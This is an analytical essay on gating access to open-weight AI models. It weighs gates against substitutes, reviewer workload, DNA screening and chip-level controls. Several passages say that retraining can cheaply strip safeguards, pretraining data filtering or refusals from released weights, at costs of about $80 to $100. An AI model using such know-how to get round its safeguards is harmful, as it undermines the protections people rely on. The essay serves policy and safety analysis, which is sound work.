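The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a gate turns away 90% of the people who would misuse a model, and 95% of those people then find an equivalent without a gate. The gate keeps the capability from 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of the would-be misusers. As a formula:

K = G × (1 − S)

G is the share of misusers the gate turns away, S is the share of those turned away who find a substitute, and K is the share of all misusers who end up without the capability. A substitute can be a copy, a repackaged version, a rival's model, or the same model on a hosting service that screens users less strictly.

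| Turned away by the gate (G) | Find a substitute (S) | Kept from the capability (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% |

Even a perfect gate would raise the result only from 4.5% to 5%, while cutting the share who find a substitute from 95% to 50% would raise it tenfold. A mediocre gate on a model with few substitutes does far better than a perfect gate on a model with many. A publisher with a popular model would therefore gain more from getting ungated copies off the hub than from adding questions to its form, though it can't do anything about rival models.

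The last two rows of the table could describe a specialised biological model trained on restricted data. Few people want it, so repackagers have little reason to convert it and a leak is less likely. Without the restricted data, nobody else can easily train another.

The share of misusers who find a substitute, S, also changes over time. When GLM-5.3 came out, no other open model was as good at hacking, so a gate might have had some effect at first. That effect would have shrunk as people posted modified versions and rivals caught up. If S rose from 10% to 95% over six months, a gate that turned away 90% of misusers would leave 81% of all misusers without the model or a substitute at first, but only 4.5% by the end. A publisher could reasonably gate such a model for its first few months, while defenders fix the flaws it finds, and then drop the gate. However, Z.ai's licence let anyone repost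 the weights, so a gate on GLM-5.3 would have needed a different licence to last that long.

### What small obstacles do in practice

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a gate on an AI model reduces downloads, let alone misuse. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 66,909 models to test which of 31 features predict a model's popularity on Hugging Face. The features included documentation length and the number of files, but not gates, and the method was designed to leave out restricted models. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of gated models but didn't estimate how many there would have been without the gates.

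Hugging Face could measure, at little expense, how many people a click-through gate puts off. With the publishers' agreement, it could add the gate to a random half of a few hundred harmless new models and compare downloads after a month. The comparison would not show how many of the people put off had bad intentions.

The best comparison comes from American laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. Some large sites restricted access and others ignored the laws, so users faced much the same choice as someone who finds a gate on one model but not on its rival. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed a panel of about 550,000 internet users and compared states where Pornhub had blocked access with states where it hadn't yet, or never did. The panel's software recorded visits even when people used a VPN.

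Total time on the 25 most popular adult sites fell by only about 10%, partly because half of that time already went to sites that ignored the laws. Of every 100 hours people had spent on sites that restricted access, they still spent about 59 there, mostly through VPNs. They moved about 21 to unrestricted sites and gave up about 21 (the total is 101 because of rounding). In the formula, G was about 41%, S about half, and K about 21%.

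S was surprisingly low, given that the unrestricted sites were free, famous and easy to find. Half of the displaced time didn't go to them. Brown and colleagues also found no noticeable move to obscure sites outside the top 25. Small obstacles seem to change some people's behavior, which supports the first two premises.

But the comparison probably makes gates on models look more effective than they are. Visiting a website is a habit that people can drop on any particular evening, while someone planning an extortion scheme has a goal and needs to get past the gate only once to download the model. The study also measured hours rather than people, and it covered only adults, whom the laws weren't meant to stop. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less often than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and many young hackers are at least as good with computers as those younger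 adults.

Searches shifted in a similar way. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* estimates from Google data that, three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. Search data can't show how many people got round the restrictions, so the browsing data is better evidence.

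### What stricter checks cost honest users

A click-through gate takes a user a minute and sometimes breaks an automated download. Manual checks take much longer, and requests for controlled-access genomic data give an idea of the wait. For *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 members of data access committees around the world. Of these, 36% said their committee usually decides in less than a week, but 58% said it takes at least two weeks and 27% at least a month.

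Incomplete forms were the most common cause of delay, which 71% mentioned. But 34% mentioned checking the researcher's identity, and 23% mentioned checking that the institution was legitimate. A gate against misuse would need both checks. Committee work wasn't part of most members' job descriptions, so they presumably fitted it in around other duties.

Other figures are similar. According to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*, the committees for a group of British dementia studies took a median of 28 days and a mean of 40, so some applicants waited far longer than a month. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture of isoform variation* tells researchers to expect approval to take three to nine weeks for data from the Framingham Heart Study and two others. Genomic data will be just as useful after a nine-week wait, but a better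 language model than the one requested may be out by then.

Small and poor institutions are likely to find strict rules hardest to meet, but even well-funded ones can struggle. In October 2025 Wake Forest University's medical research institute had to pause access to NIH controlled data because its computer systems didn't yet meet the new security standard (Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025)). An American medical centre can hire people to fix this, but a university in a low-income country might give up on the data. Researchers who need data from several places also face extra paperwork. FASEB, a federation of scientific societies, notes in its *Comments on NIH Controlled Access Data Policy and GDS Revisions* (2026) that NIH repositories use several different access systems, and suggests merging some of them.

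The select agent laws show how strict control can affect a whole field. In 2010, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only three afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The university said the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold across this kind of research (CMU Portugal, *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research*).

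Despite the laws, the number of papers, authors and organisations in the field grew after 2002, because the government put much more money into it after the anthrax letters. That funding also makes the cost figures hard to interpret. Some of it paid for secure buildings and for newcomers who hadn't published yet, so the paperwork can't account for the whole increase. Even so, the rules very likely made each experiment more expensive. *Pathogen Security* cites a worry that such policies could leave society more vulnerable by holding back research on vaccines and treatments. Slowing down the people who use GLM-5.3 to find and fix software flaws could also leave society more vulnerable.

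Manual gates also refuse some honest people, and most applicants are honest. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would misuse a model and the gate wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. If there are many substitutes and the gate keeps the capability from only 4.5% of misusers, it refuses about 440 honest applicants for every misuser it stops. If substitutes are scarce and it stops 81% of misusers, it refuses about 25. A refusal hurts honest applicants less when there are many substitutes, because they can use them too, but a gate that only sends everyone to another model isn't worth the time it takes.

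### How many hours manual review would take

The NIH's genomic archive receives about 4,430 access requests a year, according to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026). The agency estimates that each request takes the researcher 45 minutes and the institution's signing official another 30. Running the system costs the government about $7.5 million a year, or roughly $1,700 per request, though some of that money pays for registering new data. The figure doesn't seem to include the time committee members spend on reviews.

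A popular model could attract many more applicants. If a quarter of SAM 3.1's 79,176 downloads in one month came from new people, the publisher would have about 20,000 applications to review, more than 50 times the NIH's monthly number. The table compares this with a specialised model that gets 300 applications a year. The 16-minute check comes from Acelas and colleagues' cost estimate for checking DNA customers. The 75-minute review is a rough guess at how long a reviewer would need to examine a project properly, based on the NIH's estimate of the time applicants and their institutions spend.

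| Kind of review | Popular model, hours a month | Specialised model, hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute look at the form | 670 | Under 1 |
| 16-minute check of identity and record | 5,300 | 7 |
| 75-minute review of the project | 25,000 | 31 |

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the popular model would need four people to glance at every form, 33 to check identities, or about 156 to review projects. If software approved the easy cases and these were nine in ten applicants, three or four people could check the identities of the rest, but an impostor would then try to look like an easy case. The specialised model needs less than a week of one person's time each month, even for the most thorough review. Most data access committees work on this scale. In Lawson and colleagues' survey, 57% received fewer than ten requests a month.

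### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer could try to make the weights safer, so that it matters less who gets them. The most promising method is to filter the training data, for example by removing text about dangerous viruses before the model learns from it. Unlike a gate, this protection remains when the weights are copied, even if they are shared by torrent. AISI's researchers consider filtering one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. The other is an audit in which testers have the weights and retrain the model to find the worst it could do.

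*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering training data made language models more than ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as the best safeguards added after training did. But Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that retraining could quickly restore some of what developers had left out of biological models. Even without retraining, a simple statistical tool could extract some useful signals about viruses from the models.

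The results can be reconciled because retraining can undo ordinary safeguards in minutes, so a method can be ten times more resistant and still be cheap to defeat. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. That estimate assumes the attacker already has good data to retrain on, and *Deep Ignorance* argues that getting such data may become the main bottleneck.

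Maiwald and colleagues then tested filtering on protein models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the largest models noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size, which is encouraging.

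Two other results are less encouraging. Filtering caused a large loss in performance for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but almost no loss for the influenza family, which matters much more for pandemics. And when the researchers retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins, whose sequences are public, the performance came back. This cost about $80 for the largest model. The effect of filtering would last longer if the missing data were hard to get, and Bloomfield and colleagues want that to be true of data from new experiments on dangerous viruses.

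Developers may be able to make filtering harder to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a model on filtered text and, at intervals during training, adjusted its weights to make it worse at medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the largest protein model, the $80 would become $1,600. That would stop some casual misusers, but a moderately skilled person with savings could pay it.

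Filtering, unlike gating, also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, in which a developer trains a model so that the dangerous knowledge sits in a small set of weights, then deletes those weights from one version and keeps them in another. The developer could publish the first version for everyone and put the full one behind a manual gate. Most users would never need to apply, so reviewers would have far fewer requests and could spend longer on each. The public version would be a poor substitute for the full one, at least until somebody retrained it.

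### Checking the DNA order

For biological weapons, there is another chance to stop someone who already has the model, because most people would have to order the DNA. Suppliers can screen orders without knowing which model the customer used or where they got it, so screening still works after every gate has failed. It also affects far fewer people than a gate does, since most users of a biological model never order anything suspicious.

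The MIT team's test orders showed that screening is still weak in practice. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the law also leaves a gap, because the select agent rules cover a virus's synthetic DNA only when it makes up a whole genome.

Suppose better screening stopped half of the people who tried to order dangerous DNA. Adding a gate that keeps the model from 4.5% of misusers would raise the total stopped from 50% to about 52%, while a gate that keeps it from 81% would raise the total to about 90%. These rough figures assume that someone who gets past the gate is no better than average at getting past the supplier's screening, which is optimistic. Screening should therefore come first for popular models, while a specialised model with no substitute should have both screening and a gate.

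Hacking has no step like ordering DNA, so the remaining defence is to fix software flaws faster than attackers find them. Filtering is also less practical, since a model that can't read vulnerable code isn't much use to programmers. A working gate is therefore most needed for hacking models, but it is also least likely there because those models have so many substitutes.

### Whether restricting open weights makes people less safe

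Gomes argues that restricting access can cause harm by pushing people towards smuggled hardware and unmonitored suppliers, and by leaving countries without their own data centres dependent on foreign companies. Open models also let independent researchers find faults that a developer missed or kept quiet about.

Gomes would rather put the controls in the chips that run AI. A chip could keep a signed record of any large training run, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and reduce its own performance if its owner stopped reporting to a regulator. The weights could then circulate freely. Gomes accepts that this would take years, because older chips without these features would stay in use, and the few companies that make advanced chips would have to agree. The record of large training runs would also miss the retraining that removes a model's refusals, which takes little compute.

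The best reply is that restriction can be partial. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Some weights might be limited to verified users with an approved purpose, but only in high-stakes fields. They also want better safeguards inside the models and tighter DNA screening, so that the gate isn't the only defence. They warn that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, which would hurt the countries Gomes worries about more than a few narrow gates would.

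Gomes's argument is strong against a broad ban but weak against a gate on one unusual model. People can move to less visible channels only if those channels offer something as good. They do for general hacking models, so a strict gate on one would mostly inconvenience defenders and do little to stop attackers. For a biological tool that 300 people a year want, a refused applicant may have no alternative. That makes the gate more effective but a wrongful refusal more serious. A scientist in Nairobi who is refused because nobody recognises their university would lose all access to the tool.
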